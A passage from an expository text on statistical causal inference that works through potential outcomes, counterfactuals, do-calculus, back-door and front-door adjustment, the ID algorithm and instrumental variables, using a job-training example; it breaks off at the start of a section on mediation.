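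Writing Y(a) also requires assuming no interference, meaning that one unit's outcome does not depend on the treatments other units receive. Wang and colleagues give the example of vaccines, where a person's risk of infection depends partly on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. Similarly, if two people apply for one vacancy and the employer prefers trained applicants, the first applicant's result depends on whether the second enrolled in training. With interference among 100 people, each person could have 2¹⁰⁰ potential outcomes instead of two, one for every way of allocating the training. The certificates that lost value as more people held them were another case of interference. Rubin combined this assumption with the requirement that a treatment have only one version, and called the combination the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA.

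### Translating between the notations

| Quantity | Do-notation | Potential outcomes | Structural equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate under A=a | P(Y=1 ∣ do(A=a)) | P(Y(a)=1) | Probability that f_Y(a, f_M(a, ε_M), C, ε_Y) = 1 |
| Average effect | E[Y ∣ do(A=1)] − E[Y ∣ do(A=0)] | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] | Average gap between the solutions for A=1 and A=0 |
| No arrow from C to M | P(m ∣ do(A=a, C=c)) = P(m ∣ do(A=a)) | M(a, c) = M(a) | C is not an input of f_M |
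| Employment after universal enrolment, among people who then lack a certificate | P(Y=1 ∣ do(A=1), M=0) | P(Y(1)=1 ∣ M(1)=0) | Select units and solve for Y, both in the altered model |
| Employment after universal enrolment, among people who lack a certificate now | none | P(Y(1)=1 ∣ M=0) | Select units in the original model, solve for Y in the altered one |
| Effect on one person | none | Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) | Gap between the two solutions for that person's errors |

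In the third row, the potential-outcome version is stronger than the do-version because it requires that motivation have no direct effect on anyone's certificate, while the do-version requires only that the overall rates stay the same.

The quantities in the fourth and fifth rows look alike but describe different groups of people. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) makes this point with an example about education, skill and salary. In the job-training model, the people who would lack a certificate after universal enrolment are those who would fail to earn one on the course. Half of them are highly motivated, so their employment rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. Most people who lack a certificate now never enrolled, and many of them would earn one if they did. Under the structural equations given earlier, 52% of everyone who now lacks a certificate would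 have a job after enrolling. A careers adviser talking to someone without a certificate needs this second figure. Do-notation cannot express it, because it combines M=0 in the actual world with Y(1), the outcome in a world where the person enrols.

### Working out what would have happened to one person

A counterfactual, in the narrow sense, is a statement about what would have happened to a unit had something been different, given what did happen. *Causal Inference in Statistics* sets out three steps for computing one:

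1. Abduction: use the evidence about the unit to infer its error terms.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with a constant.
3. Prediction: solve the altered model using the inferred errors.

The textbook applies them to a student called Joe. X is the time a student spends in an after-school remedial programme, H is the amount of homework and Y is the exam score, all in standard deviations above the mean. The school assigns places in the programme at random. The equations are

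H = 0.5X + U_H

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would he have scored if he had done twice as much homework?

Abduction gives U_H = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and U_Y = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75. The action step replaces the equation for homework with H = 2. The prediction is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90, which matches the textbook.

The do-operator gives a lower number: if every student did H = 2, the average score among those with Joe's remedial time would be 0.35 + 0.8 = 1.15. Joe's counterfactual score is 0.75 higher because he did that much better than the equation predicts for someone with his remedial time and homework. The calculation assumes that he would have kept this advantage if he had done more homework. If he did well because he was unusually well rested, an extra evening's homework might have reduced the advantage.

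His other error, U_H, did not affect this answer because the action deleted the homework equation, but it matters for a question about the remedial programme. If Joe had spent X = 1.5 there, his homework would have been 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 and his score 1.05 + 0.6 + 0.75 = 2.40. *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2017) gives a shortcut for linear models, in which the counterfactual score is the actual score plus the total effect times the change in X. The total effect is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9, so Joe's score would have been 1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.40, the same as before.

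Usually the evidence does not determine the errors exactly, so abduction means updating their probabilities. Suppose someone in the job-training model did not enrol and has no job. Before we know their employment status, a non-participant has a 20% chance of being highly motivated. Learning that they are unemployed lowers this to about 14%. It also makes a high ε_Y more likely, which reduces their chance of having a job under either treatment. The probability that they would have found work if they had enrolled is 46%, compared with 67% for the population as a whole.

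### What experiments leave undecided

The 46% figure depends on more than the model's probabilities, as a simpler example shows. Let A and U be independent fair coins, where A is the treatment and nobody observes U. In the first model, Y = U. In the second, Y = A xor U, which is 1 when exactly one coin is 1.

| U | First model: Y(0) | First model: Y(1) | Second model: Y(0) | Second model: Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
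| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, half of the treated units and half of the untreated units have Y = 1, and setting A to either value also gives P(Y=1) = 0.5. The average effect is therefore zero in both, so a randomised trial of any size could not distinguish them. But the treatment changes nobody's outcome in the first model and everybody's in the second. An untreated patient who died (Y = 0) would have died even with treatment in the first model, but would have survived with it in the second.

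A bet described by Wang and colleagues has the structure of the second model. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing tails is no more likely to win than guessing heads, so the effect of the guess under the do-operator is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you the money.

The job-training model has the same ambiguity. Under the original equations, the programme gets 36% of people a job they would otherwise not have, and nobody loses a job because of it. Suppose that, for participants only, Y is instead 1 when ε_Y is above 1 minus the entry in the employment table, rather than below the entry. Each entry is still the probability of employment, so every observational study and every experiment on these variables would have the same expected results. But the programme now gets 52% of people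 a job and leaves 16% without a job they would otherwise have had, so the average effect is still 0.36.

This could matter in a dispute over a contract that pays the training provider for a participant's job only if the participant would probably have been unemployed without the course. Among participants with jobs, 47% would have been unemployed without the course under the original equations and 68% under the altered ones, so the provider would be paid only under the altered equations. No randomized trial could settle which equations are correct. The quantity P(Y(0)=0 | A=1, Y=1) is called the probability of necessity, and there is debate about whether courts should rely on such quantities.

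An analyst can remove the ambiguity by assuming monotonicity, which here means that the programme never leaves anyone jobless who would otherwise have had a job, so Y(0) ≤ Y(1) for every person. The share it helps must then equal the average effect of 0.36. Monotonicity may be reasonable for some treatments, but the trial results of 0.67 and 0.31 are not evidence for it, since they fit the altered equations equally well. Without it, those results allow any share from 36% to 67%. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) recommends separating the testable part of a model from the counterfactual part. Its method lets an analyst hold the testable part fixed and choose the counterfactual part explicitly, as an assumption that no data can falsify.

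### Association, intervention and counterfactual

These differences fit a hierarchy with three levels. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, set it out as a ranking of questions by how much information each requires. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give each level a formal language:

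- Association, P(y | a): how does seeing A change what one should expect of Y?
- Intervention, P(y | do(a)): what would happen to Y if someone set A?
- Counterfactual, for example P(Y(1)=1 | A=0, Y=0): what would have happened to these units if A had been different?

The main example has a different answer at each level. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors usually prescribe a drug to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients have. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. At the first level, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, so it looks beneficial. At the second level, 25% would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did, so it is harmful on average. At the third level, about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it, since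 hardly any of them were resistant.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural models, data from one level do not determine the answers at the levels above. The two coin models illustrate the gap between the second level and the third. There are exceptions, such as a trial in which everyone recovered with a treatment and nobody recovered without it, from which we would know every individual effect. The theorem concerns data alone, so adding assumptions, such as those in a causal graph, may still make it possible to answer questions at a higher level.

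The effect of treatment on the treated, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1], is the average effect among people who chose the treatment. A ministry considering closing the programme would want to know this effect, since the closure would affect those people. It belongs to the third level, although it is much easier to interpret than the probability of necessity. Do-notation cannot express it because the condition A=1 in E[Y | do(A=0), A=1] would have to hold after the intervention sets A to 0.

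In the job-training model, 76% of participants have jobs. Without the programme, 40% of them would have had jobs (0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.40), so the effect on the treated is 0.36. This equals the average effect only because the programme works equally well in both motivation groups. If the effect were 0.46 for highly motivated people and 0.26 for the rest, the population average would still be 0.36, but the effect on participants would be 0.42. Pearl shows that the two effects are always equal in linear models, where every unit responds to treatment in the same way.

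An experiment can measure the effect on the treated, even though that effect is a counterfactual quantity. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, describe a procedure called counterfactual randomisation. In the training example, researchers would first record whether each person chooses to enrol, and then use a lottery to decide who does. Among people who chose to enrol, researchers observe Y(1) for those who win the lottery and Y(0) for those who lose. A trial that recruits only volunteers works in much the same way. The procedure requires that asking people for their choice, and then overruling it, has no effect of its own on whether they find work.

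No physical procedure can sample from the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1), because it would have to both treat and not treat the same person. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual distribution "realizable" if physical operations can produce samples from it. Experiments can therefore sample from only some of the distributions at the third level.

### Single-world intervention graphs

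The usual condition for estimating an effect from observational data is exchangeability, which means that within each group defined by C, the treatment people received is independent of Y(a). An ordinary DAG has nodes for A and Y but not for Y(a), so d-separation cannot be used to check this condition directly. In 2013 Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced the single-world intervention graph (SWIG), which does include potential outcomes. Wang and colleagues, including Richardson and Robins, describe how to build one.

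First, split the treatment node into two. One half is the random variable A, the treatment people would choose for themselves, and it keeps all the arrows into the original node. The other half is the fixed value a, the treatment they are given, and it keeps all the arrows out. No arrow joins the halves. Second, relabel every descendant of a as a potential outcome. In the job-training graph M becomes M(a) and Y becomes Y(a), while C keeps its name because the treatment does not affect it. The new graph has these arrows:

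- C → A
- C → Y(a)
- a → M(a)
- a → Y(a)
- M(a) → Y(a)

The ordinary rules of d-separation then apply, except that any path through the fixed node a is blocked because a is a constant. The only path between A and Y(a) is A ← C → Y(a), and conditioning on C blocks it, so A is independent of Y(a) given C.

The model's figures are consistent with this. Among highly motivated people, 46% of participants would have had a job without the programme, the same as the share of non-participants who do have one. Without conditioning on C, the shares differ (40% and 22%) because the path through motivation is open. The only path between A and the certificate M(a) is A ← C → Y(a) ← M(a), which the collider Y(a) blocks. A is therefore independent of M(a) without adjustment, and comparing participants with non-participants gives the programme's effect on certificates, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

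*Causal Inference in Statistics* reaches the same result for Y(a) in a different way. With A held constant, Y(a) varies only because of C and the errors ε_M and ε_Y. Conditioning on any set of variables that separates A from those sources makes A independent of Y(a). The analyst has to keep two graphs in mind, one with the arrows into A and one without them. A SWIG shows the chosen treatment and the potential outcome on one graph, which helps in complicated cases. Wang and colleagues give an example with two treatments where Pearl, in *Causality*, denied that a certain independence followed from the graph, but splitting both treatment nodes shows that it does.

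The graph is "single-world" because a takes one value at a time. Setting a = 1 gives a graph with Y(1), and setting a = 0 gives a graph with Y(0), but no SWIG contains both. SWIGs therefore imply that A is independent of Y(1) given C and of Y(0) given C, but not that A is independent of the pair given C. The independent-errors model does imply this joint independence, and the two models differ most over mediation. The separate independences are enough to identify the average effect. They are also enough for the effect on the treated, which conditions on the treatment people chose, because each of its terms involves only one potential outcome.

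### Doing without counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal inference should not use counterfactuals. He objected to treating Y(1) and Y(0) as two random variables with a joint distribution, because they can never be observed together. His alternative, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, uses decision theory to describe how observations and consequences depend on decisions, and states causal assumptions as conditional independences among them. For the training programme, the analyst would compare the distribution of employment under a decision to enrol people with the distribution under a decision not to, without having to suppose that each person has two outcomes.

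Pearl answers that a structural model gives the joint statement an ordinary meaning. In the model, "Joe would recover with the drug and die without it" describes one event, though it sounds like two incompatible ones. The event is that Joe has background factors that would lead to recovery in the model altered to give him the drug and to death in the model altered to withhold it. A doctor can say that Joe has an 80% chance of having such factors, much as she might give the chance that he has a particular gene.

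This answers the objection that the joint distribution is meaningless, at least for anyone who accepts that the outcome is a fixed function of the treatment and background factors. Someone who thinks chance still plays a part once those factors are settled need not accept the answer. A practical difficulty also remains, because no experiment could show which of the two coin models is true, even though both have definite joint distributions.

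How much this matters depends on the decision. If a ministry cares only about the total number of people in work, the original and the altered job-training equations lead to the same choice, and Dawid's approach is sufficient. If it thinks that putting someone out of work is worse than failing to get someone else a job, it needs to know whether the programme harms nobody or 16% of people. That question can be expressed with potential outcomes but not in Dawid's framework, and answering it requires an assumption, such as monotonicity, that the ministry would have to defend on other grounds.

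## When a total effect can be computed from data

Researchers who want to know what would happen if everyone enrolled usually have data only on people who chose for themselves whether to enroll. Identification means showing that a causal quantity equals a formula in the distribution of the observed data, given stated assumptions. This is a separate problem from sampling error. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe identification questions as ones that may remain unanswered even with large samples.

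*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2006) defines the effect of A on Y as identifiable from a graph if any two models with that graph and the same positive probabilities for the observed variables also have the same P(y | do(a)). Finding two such models with different values of P(y | do(a)) is therefore enough to prove that the effect is not identifiable.

The job-training model provides such a pair if nobody records motivation, so that the analyst sees only enrolment, certificates and jobs. The employment rate is 84% for participants with a certificate and 44% for those without, compared with 36% and 16% for non-participants. The original model produces these rates, and its total effect is 0.36. A second model, in which motivation has no effect on anything, produces the same rates through enrolment and the certificate alone. In that model the raw difference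 of 0.54 is the true effect. Both models fit the same graph, because an arrow allows an effect of zero, and no amount of data on A, M and Y could distinguish them.

### Exchangeability and positivity

With motivation recorded, two assumptions are enough to identify the effect, provided that consistency also holds. One is exchangeability, the independence of treatment and potential outcomes within groups defined by C:

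A ⫫ Y(a) | C, for a = 0 and a = 1

Cinelli and colleagues note that a structural model with independent errors implies this condition when the treatment and the outcome share no causes except the recorded covariates. The condition fails if they share another cause. For example, owning a car might make it easier both to attend the course and to get to a job. Participants would then be more likely to own cars than equally motivated non-participants, and part of the difference in employment would be due to car ownership.

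Positivity says that both treatments occur in every covariate group:

0 < P(A=1 | C=c) < 1, for every c that occurs

A policy that applies to everyone violates the positivity assumption. *Methodological Foundations of Modern Causal Inference in Social Science Research* (2024) gives the example of a state's rules on sports gambling and their effect on suicide risk. All residents are subject to the rules, so nobody in the state can serve as a comparison.

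Positivity can also fail in just one group. Suppose the training provider rejects all applicants with low motivation. The data still show that enrolment raises employment from 0.46 to 0.82 among the highly motivated, but the employment rate of those with low motivation if they enrolled could be anything from 0 to 1. As they make up half the population, P(Y(1)=1) could be anything from 0.41 to 0.91. P(Y(0)=1) is still 0.31, so the average effect lies between 0.10 and 0.60. An analyst who reports a single figure here has extrapolated from one group to the other, perhaps without noticing, because a regression model does this automatically.

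*Positivity* (2022) distinguishes deterministic violations from stochastic ones. The provider's admission rule is a deterministic violation, so a larger sample would not help. A stochastic violation occurs when members of a group could have received the treatment but, by chance, none in the sample did. Both leave an empty cell in a table, so telling them apart requires knowing how people came to be treated.

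### The adjustment formula

The derivation starts from the potential outcome and ends with quantities that the analyst can observe:

1. P(Y(a)=1) = Σ_c P(c) P(Y(a)=1 | C=c), by the ordinary rules of probability.
2. = Σ_c P(c) P(Y(a)=1 | A=a, C=c), by exchangeability. Positivity also enters at this step, because the new term has no meaning in a group where nobody received treatment a.
3. = Σ_c P(c) P(Y=1 | A=a, C=c), by consistency, because people who received a show the outcome Y(a).

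The last line is the adjustment formula, the same expression that the truncated factorisation gave. In the job-training model it gives

P(Y(1)=1) = 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.67

P(Y(0)=1) = 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.31

and the difference is 0.36, the true effect. The calculation uses only the share of people in each motivation group and the employment rates that an observational study would record. It does not use M at all.

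### Choosing what to adjust for

The back-door criterion is a graphical test of whether a set of variables can take the place of C in the formula. As Wang and colleagues state it, the set must meet two conditions:

- it contains no descendant of A
- it blocks every back-door path from A to Y

In the job-training graph, {C} satisfies the back-door criterion because it blocks the only back-door path, A ← C → Y. The empty set does not satisfy the criterion because it leaves that path open. If researchers have measured all the parents of A, the set of those parents always satisfies the criterion.

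The adjustment set need not contain the confounder itself. Suppose motivated people enroll more often only because they are more likely to attend an information evening. The back-door path is then A ← attendance ← C → Y, and a researcher who recorded attendance could adjust for it instead of measuring motivation.

Adjusting for a variable that precedes the treatment can also introduce bias. In a different graph, an adviser's rating of each jobseeker might depend on family encouragement, which also leads people to enrol, and on the jobseeker's contacts among employers, which also lead to jobs. The path A ← encouragement → rating ← contacts → Y is blocked because the rating is a collider, and adjusting for the rating opens it. An analyst therefore needs a graph to know whether adjusting for everything measured before treatment would introduce bias.

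The ban on descendants of A matters most for mediators. An analyst who adjusts for both motivation and the certificate compares participants with non-participants who have the same certificate status. The difference is 0.3 among people with a certificate and 0.1 among people without one. Since 55% of the population hold certificates, the adjustment formula gives 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.21. The programme's total effect is 0.36, but much of it arises because the programme helps people earn certificates, and comparing people with the same certificate status removes that part.

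Adjusting for a descendant of a mediator also causes bias, even if the descendant affects nothing. Suppose 80% of certificate holders mention the certificate on an online profile, nobody else does, and employers never look at the profiles. Adjusting for motivation and the profile gives an effect of about 0.28, partly because the profile is a proxy for the certificate, so holding the profile fixed partly holds the certificate fixed.

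Wang and colleagues explain the bias differently, by drawing the mediator's error term, ε_M, on the graph. Here ε_M stands for whatever else determines whether someone earns a certificate, such as aptitude for exams. The certificate is a collider on the path A → M ← ε_M, and the profile is its descendant, so conditioning on the profile makes enrolment and ε_M dependent. Participants whose profiles mention no certificate include many who took the course and failed the exam, while most non-participants without a mention never had the course to help them. The two groups therefore differ in aptitude, which affects employment through the certificate, and an open non-causal path runs from A through ε_M to Y.

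The back-door criterion is sufficient for adjustment to work, but not necessary. For example, suppose a certificate of attendance depends only on enrolment and chance, and employers ignore it. The criterion rules out adjusting for the certificate because it is a descendant of A, but adjusting for it would do no harm as long as positivity held. Wang and colleagues mention later criteria that give the exact conditions under which adjustment works, though these don't cover other kinds of formula.

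### The front-door formula

Sometimes no set of measured variables blocks the back-door paths, but a mediator makes the effect identifiable anyway. Suppose that nobody has recorded motivation, and change the job-training model in one respect: the programme now helps people find work only by helping them earn the certificate. There is no arrow A → Y, and

P(Y=1) = 0.1 + 0.4M + 0.3C

The rest of the model is unchanged. The employment rate is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66 for participants and 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.28 for non-participants, a raw gap of 0.38. The programme raises the share with certificates by 0.5, and each certificate adds 0.4 to the probability of employment, so the true effect is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

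An analyst can compute the total effect of A on Y without data on C by estimating the effect of A on M and the effect of M on Y, then combining them.

As before, the effect of A on M needs no adjustment, so P(m | do(a)) = P(m | a).

For the effect of M on Y, the back-door path is M ← A ← C → Y. Enrolment blocks it, and enrolment is recorded. The adjustment formula, with M as the treatment and A as the covariate, gives

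P(y | do(m)) = Σ_a' P(a') P(y | m, a')

where a' runs over both values of A. Since enrolment affects employment only through the certificate, the employment rate under do(a) is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each certificate status is under do(a):

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a' P(a') P(y | m, a')

This is the front-door formula, which Pearl published in 1995. The observed employment rates that go into it are as follows.

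| | Participants | Non-participants | Average, weighted by P(a') |
|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without certificate | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Half the population enrols, so each average gives the two groups equal weight. The formula then gives

P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.57

P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.37

The difference is 0.20, as expected. The analyst measured how much enrolment affects certificates and how much certificates affect employment. This does not break the rule against adjusting for a mediator, because the analyst did not compare people with the same certificates.

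The mediator has to meet strict conditions. It must lie on every directed path from A to Y, no open back-door path may lead from A to M, and A must block every back-door path from M to Y. These conditions rely on the missing arrow from C to M, which is open to question. If researchers have measured other baseline covariates, they can apply the formula within each covariate group and average the results, which is the version that Shpitser (2023) derives in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*

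A direct arrow A → Y violates the first condition, and *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026), which extends the method to sets of variables, also excludes such an arrow. In the original job-training model, which has this arrow, certificates raise employment by 0.4 among participants and 0.2 among non-participants, or 0.3 on average. Applying the formula anyway gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, compared with a true effect of 0.36, because the formula counts only what passes through the certificate. A different formula would not help, because the two models at the start of this section both have a direct arrow and agree on every observed rate, yet have different effects.

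### The three rules of do-calculus

The front-door derivation depended on noticing that two effects could be estimated separately and then combined. Do-calculus, from the same 1995 paper, consists of three general rules for such arguments. Each rule allows the analyst to rewrite an expression if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in a modified graph. Here X, Y, Z and W are any disjoint sets of variables, and X or W may be empty.

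| Rule | Equation | Modification of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add or drop an observation | P(y ∣ do(x), z, w) = P(y ∣ do(x), w) | Remove the arrows into X |
| 2. Exchange an intervention and an observation | P(y ∣ do(x), do(z), w) = P(y ∣ do(x), z, w) | Remove the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z |
| 3. Add or drop an intervention | P(y ∣ do(x), do(z), w) = P(y ∣ do(x), w) | Remove the arrows into X, then the arrows into each member of Z that is not an ancestor of W |

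An ancestor of W is a variable with a directed path to W. Rule 1 is ordinary d-separation, applied after an intervention on X. Rule 2 holds when every open path between Z and Y starts with an arrow out of Z, because observing Z and setting it then have the same implications for Y. The back-door criterion is an application of Rule 2: P(y | do(a), c) = P(y | a, c) if C blocks the back-door paths. Rule 3 removes an intervention that makes no difference to Y. It treats ancestors of W separately because an intervention that affects W also changes which people have W = w, which can change the outcome rate in that group without affecting anyone's outcome.

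The rules supply a proof of the step that joined the two halves of the front-door formula. Probability theory gives

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | do(a)) P(y | do(a), m)

The last factor combines an intervention on enrolment with an observation of the certificate, and we want to turn it into P(y | do(m)).

1. Remove the arrows into A and out of M. The only arrows left are A → M and C → Y, so M is d-separated from Y. Rule 2 allows m to become do(m), which gives P(y | do(a), do(m)).
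2. Remove the arrows into A and into M. Enrolment now has no arrows at all, so it is d-separated from Y. Rule 3 allows do(a) to be dropped, which gives P(y | do(m)).

If the graph had an arrow A → Y, step 1 would still work because rule 2 conditions on A, but step 2 would fail because A would still have an arrow to Y.

Huang and Valtorta show that rule 1 is redundant because applying rule 2 and then rule 3 gives the same result. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) adds a lemma that the graphical conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so if a condition fails, at least one model with that graph violates the rule's equation.

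Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, translate the rules into potential outcomes, with d-separation tests on single-world intervention graphs. Rule 2 becomes a general form of exchangeability. Rule 3 has no simple reading in this notation, because it equates distributions in two hypothetical worlds on the basis of an independence in a third. They show that a simpler rule can replace it:

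P(Y(x, z)) = P(Y(x)), if no directed path leads from the fixed value z to Y in the graph for setting both x and z

Setting a variable that does not affect the outcome leaves the outcome unchanged. The new version is equivalent to do-calculus for ordinary interventions but also applies to nested counterfactuals such as Y(a, M(a')), which do-notation cannot express.

### An algorithm that finds every formula

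The rules of do-calculus do not specify which one to apply next. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) works through the front-door proof and describes such derivations as elegant but by no means obvious. If an analyst has searched for a derivation for a week without success, there may be none, or the analyst may have missed a step.

The ID algorithm removes this uncertainty. Jin Tian developed the general method, and Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl simplified it. Shpitser describes a modern version. It starts by replacing each hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow, so the front-door graph becomes A → M → Y with A ↔ Y. The procedure is then:

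1. Keep Y and every variable with a directed path to Y that avoids A. Here these are M and Y.
2. Sort them into groups linked by double-headed arrows, which gives {M} and {Y}.
3. Write the effect as a product with one factor for each group, summed over the variables other than Y. Here the factors are P(m | do(a)) and P(y | do(m)).
4. Compute each factor by "fixing" all the variables outside the group, one at a time. To fix a variable is to divide by its conditional probability and delete every arrowhead pointing at it.

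A variable can be fixed only if no chain of double-headed arrows links it to any of its descendants. At first M can be fixed but A cannot, because A ↔ Y links A to its descendant Y. Fixing M deletes A → M, so Y is no longer a descendant of A, and A can be fixed too. This yields the factor for {Y}. For {M}, the algorithm fixes Y first, which deletes A ↔ Y, and then A. Multiplying the two factors and summing over M gives the front-door formula.

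With an arrow A → Y, the first of these sequences cannot be completed. Fixing M leaves A → Y and A ↔ Y in place, so A can never be fixed and the algorithm reports failure. The algorithm never needs to backtrack, because fixing only removes arrows and so cannot prevent another variable from being fixed later. This keeps the search fast even on large graphs.

Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, and Huang and Valtorta (2006) each proved that a complete algorithm exists and that do-calculus can reproduce its results. Do-calculus is therefore complete, meaning that its rules, together with ordinary probability theory, yield a formula for every effect that the graph identifies. If the ID algorithm fails, no formula for the effect in terms of the observed distribution follows from the graph alone. Shpitser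 and Pearl extended the result to effects within observed subgroups in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*.

Whenever the identification algorithm fails, the graph contains a structure called a hedge. In the simplest case, a hidden common cause links the treatment A to the outcome Y, which A also affects directly, and the hedge is the pair of sets {Y} and {A, Y}. Shpitser corrects a published corollary about hedges, though the algorithm itself was correct. The corollary said that an effect is unidentifiable if a hedge exists for any subset of its treatments and outcomes. His counterexample is a graph in which the effect of setting two treatments together is identifiable, although the effect of setting one of them alone is not.

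When the algorithm fails, it returns a pair of graphs for constructing a hedge, not the exact hedge. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) modifies that pair into a structure guaranteed to contain a hedge, which helps locate the obstacle. In the job-training example, the obstacle is the hidden common cause of enrolment and employment, and recording motivation would remove it.

The completeness theorem assumes that the analyst has the full joint distribution of the observed variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm the theorem for that case but prove that completeness fails when the data come in arbitrary fragments. In their counterexample, a hidden factor affects both X and Z, X affects W, and Z affects T. Separate surveys record the pairs (X, Z), (X, T) and (Z, W), and the goal is to find the joint distribution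 of W and T.

Suppose each variable in the model is −1 or 1 with equal probability. If the correlation of X with Z is c, that of Z with W is ca and that of X with T is cb, then the correlation of W with T is cab. The analyst can compute it as (ca)(cb)/c unless c is zero. In that case the answer is zero, but the formula divides by zero. Kivva and colleagues prove that the three surveys always determine the answer. They also prove that no single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division gives it for every model, and do-calculus can only produce formulas of that kind.

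### When the graph alone is not enough

When the ID algorithm fails, assumptions that the graph does not express can still identify an effect. In the original job-training model, with its direct arrow and unrecorded motivation, the ministry could send invitation letters (R) to a random half of the population. A letter would raise enrolment from 0.7 to 0.9 among the highly motivated and from 0.1 to 0.3 among the rest, and would have no other effect. R would then be an instrumental variable because it affects the treatment, shares no causes with the outcome and influences the outcome only through the treatment.

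Overall, 60% of invited people enrol, compared with 40% of the others. The employment rate is 0.526 among invited people and 0.454 among the others. Wang and colleagues point out that an instrument alone does not identify the average effect. Many people would enrol with or without a letter, and many would enrol in neither case, so the analyst never observes their outcomes under the other treatment. From R, A and Y, the analyst can conclude only that the effect lies between −0.09 and 0.71. Narrowing the answer to a range in this way is called partial identification.

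If the programme has the same average effect at every level of motivation, however, the effect is the gain in employment divided by the gain in enrolment:

(0.526 − 0.454) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.072 / 0.20 = 0.36

This is correct because the assumption is true in the model. A DAG cannot represent the assumption, since an arrow does not show whether an effect is the same for everyone.

### Which assumptions data can contradict

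Cinelli and colleagues call identifying assumptions untestable "by their nature", and *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) says that exchangeability is untestable in practice. For example, the two models with effects of 0.36 and 0.54 produce identical data on A, M and Y, but exchangeability without adjustment holds in only one of them. According to Cinelli and colleagues, one of the field's failures is that many studies rely on an unjustified assumption that every relevant confounder was measured.

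Other assumptions can conflict with the data. If researchers have recorded motivation, they can test the only independence the job-training graph implies, which is that motivation and the certificate are independent given enrolment. They can also partly check positivity by looking for empty or nearly empty groups in the data. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) shows that positivity matters in theory too, because leaving it out leads to wrong conclusions about which effects are identifiable. The paper also shows that an earlier proof about combining several experiments no longer holds once positivity is assumed.

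The front-door assumptions seem as untestable as exchangeability, since they concern a hidden variable. But *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022) shows that an additional "anchor" variable can expose them to the data. The invitation letter can serve as one. If enrolment affects employment only through the certificate, then setting everyone's certificate to m should give invited and uninvited people the same employment rate. That rate is

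Σ_a P(a | r) P(Y=1 | r, a, m)

which contains only observed quantities. In the front-door version of the model, with m = 1, it is 0.65 whether or not people received a letter. In the original model it is 0.63 with a letter and 0.57 without, because invited people enrol more often and enrolment has a direct effect. A large enough survey would therefore reveal that the front-door formula, with its estimate of 0.15, does not apply. No ordinary conditional independence among the observed variables would do so. Such a restriction is called a Verma constraint, and *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) develops statistical tests based on it.

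The test itself assumes that the letter affects employment only through enrolment and that the letter and employment share no causes. As with the training lottery, randomisation guarantees only the second part. A failed test therefore shows that some assumption is wrong but doesn't identify which one, since the letter might itself have encouraged people to look for work. A passed test is even weaker evidence, because two violations can cancel.

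## Direct and indirect effects defined with a mediator

Enrolling everyone in the job-training programme would raise employment by 36 percentage points, partly through the certificate and partly by other routes. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, points out that holding a variable fixed can isolate the direct effect but not the indirect effect. Fixing the certificate M blocks A → M → Y and leaves the direct arrow A → Y, but no variable lies on the direct arrow that could be fixed to block it. A year earlier, Pearl had concluded in his book *Causality* that "indirect effect" had no operational meaning.

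### Holding the mediator at one value

The controlled direct effect is the effect of A on Y when an intervention also gives everyone the same mediator value, m:

CDE(m) = E[Y | do(A=1, M=m)] − E[Y | do(A=0, M=m)] = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

Half the population in the job-training model is highly motivated, so each employment rate below is the average of the two motivation groups' rates.

| | Nobody has a certificate (M=0) | Everyone has a certificate (M=1) |
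|---|---|---|
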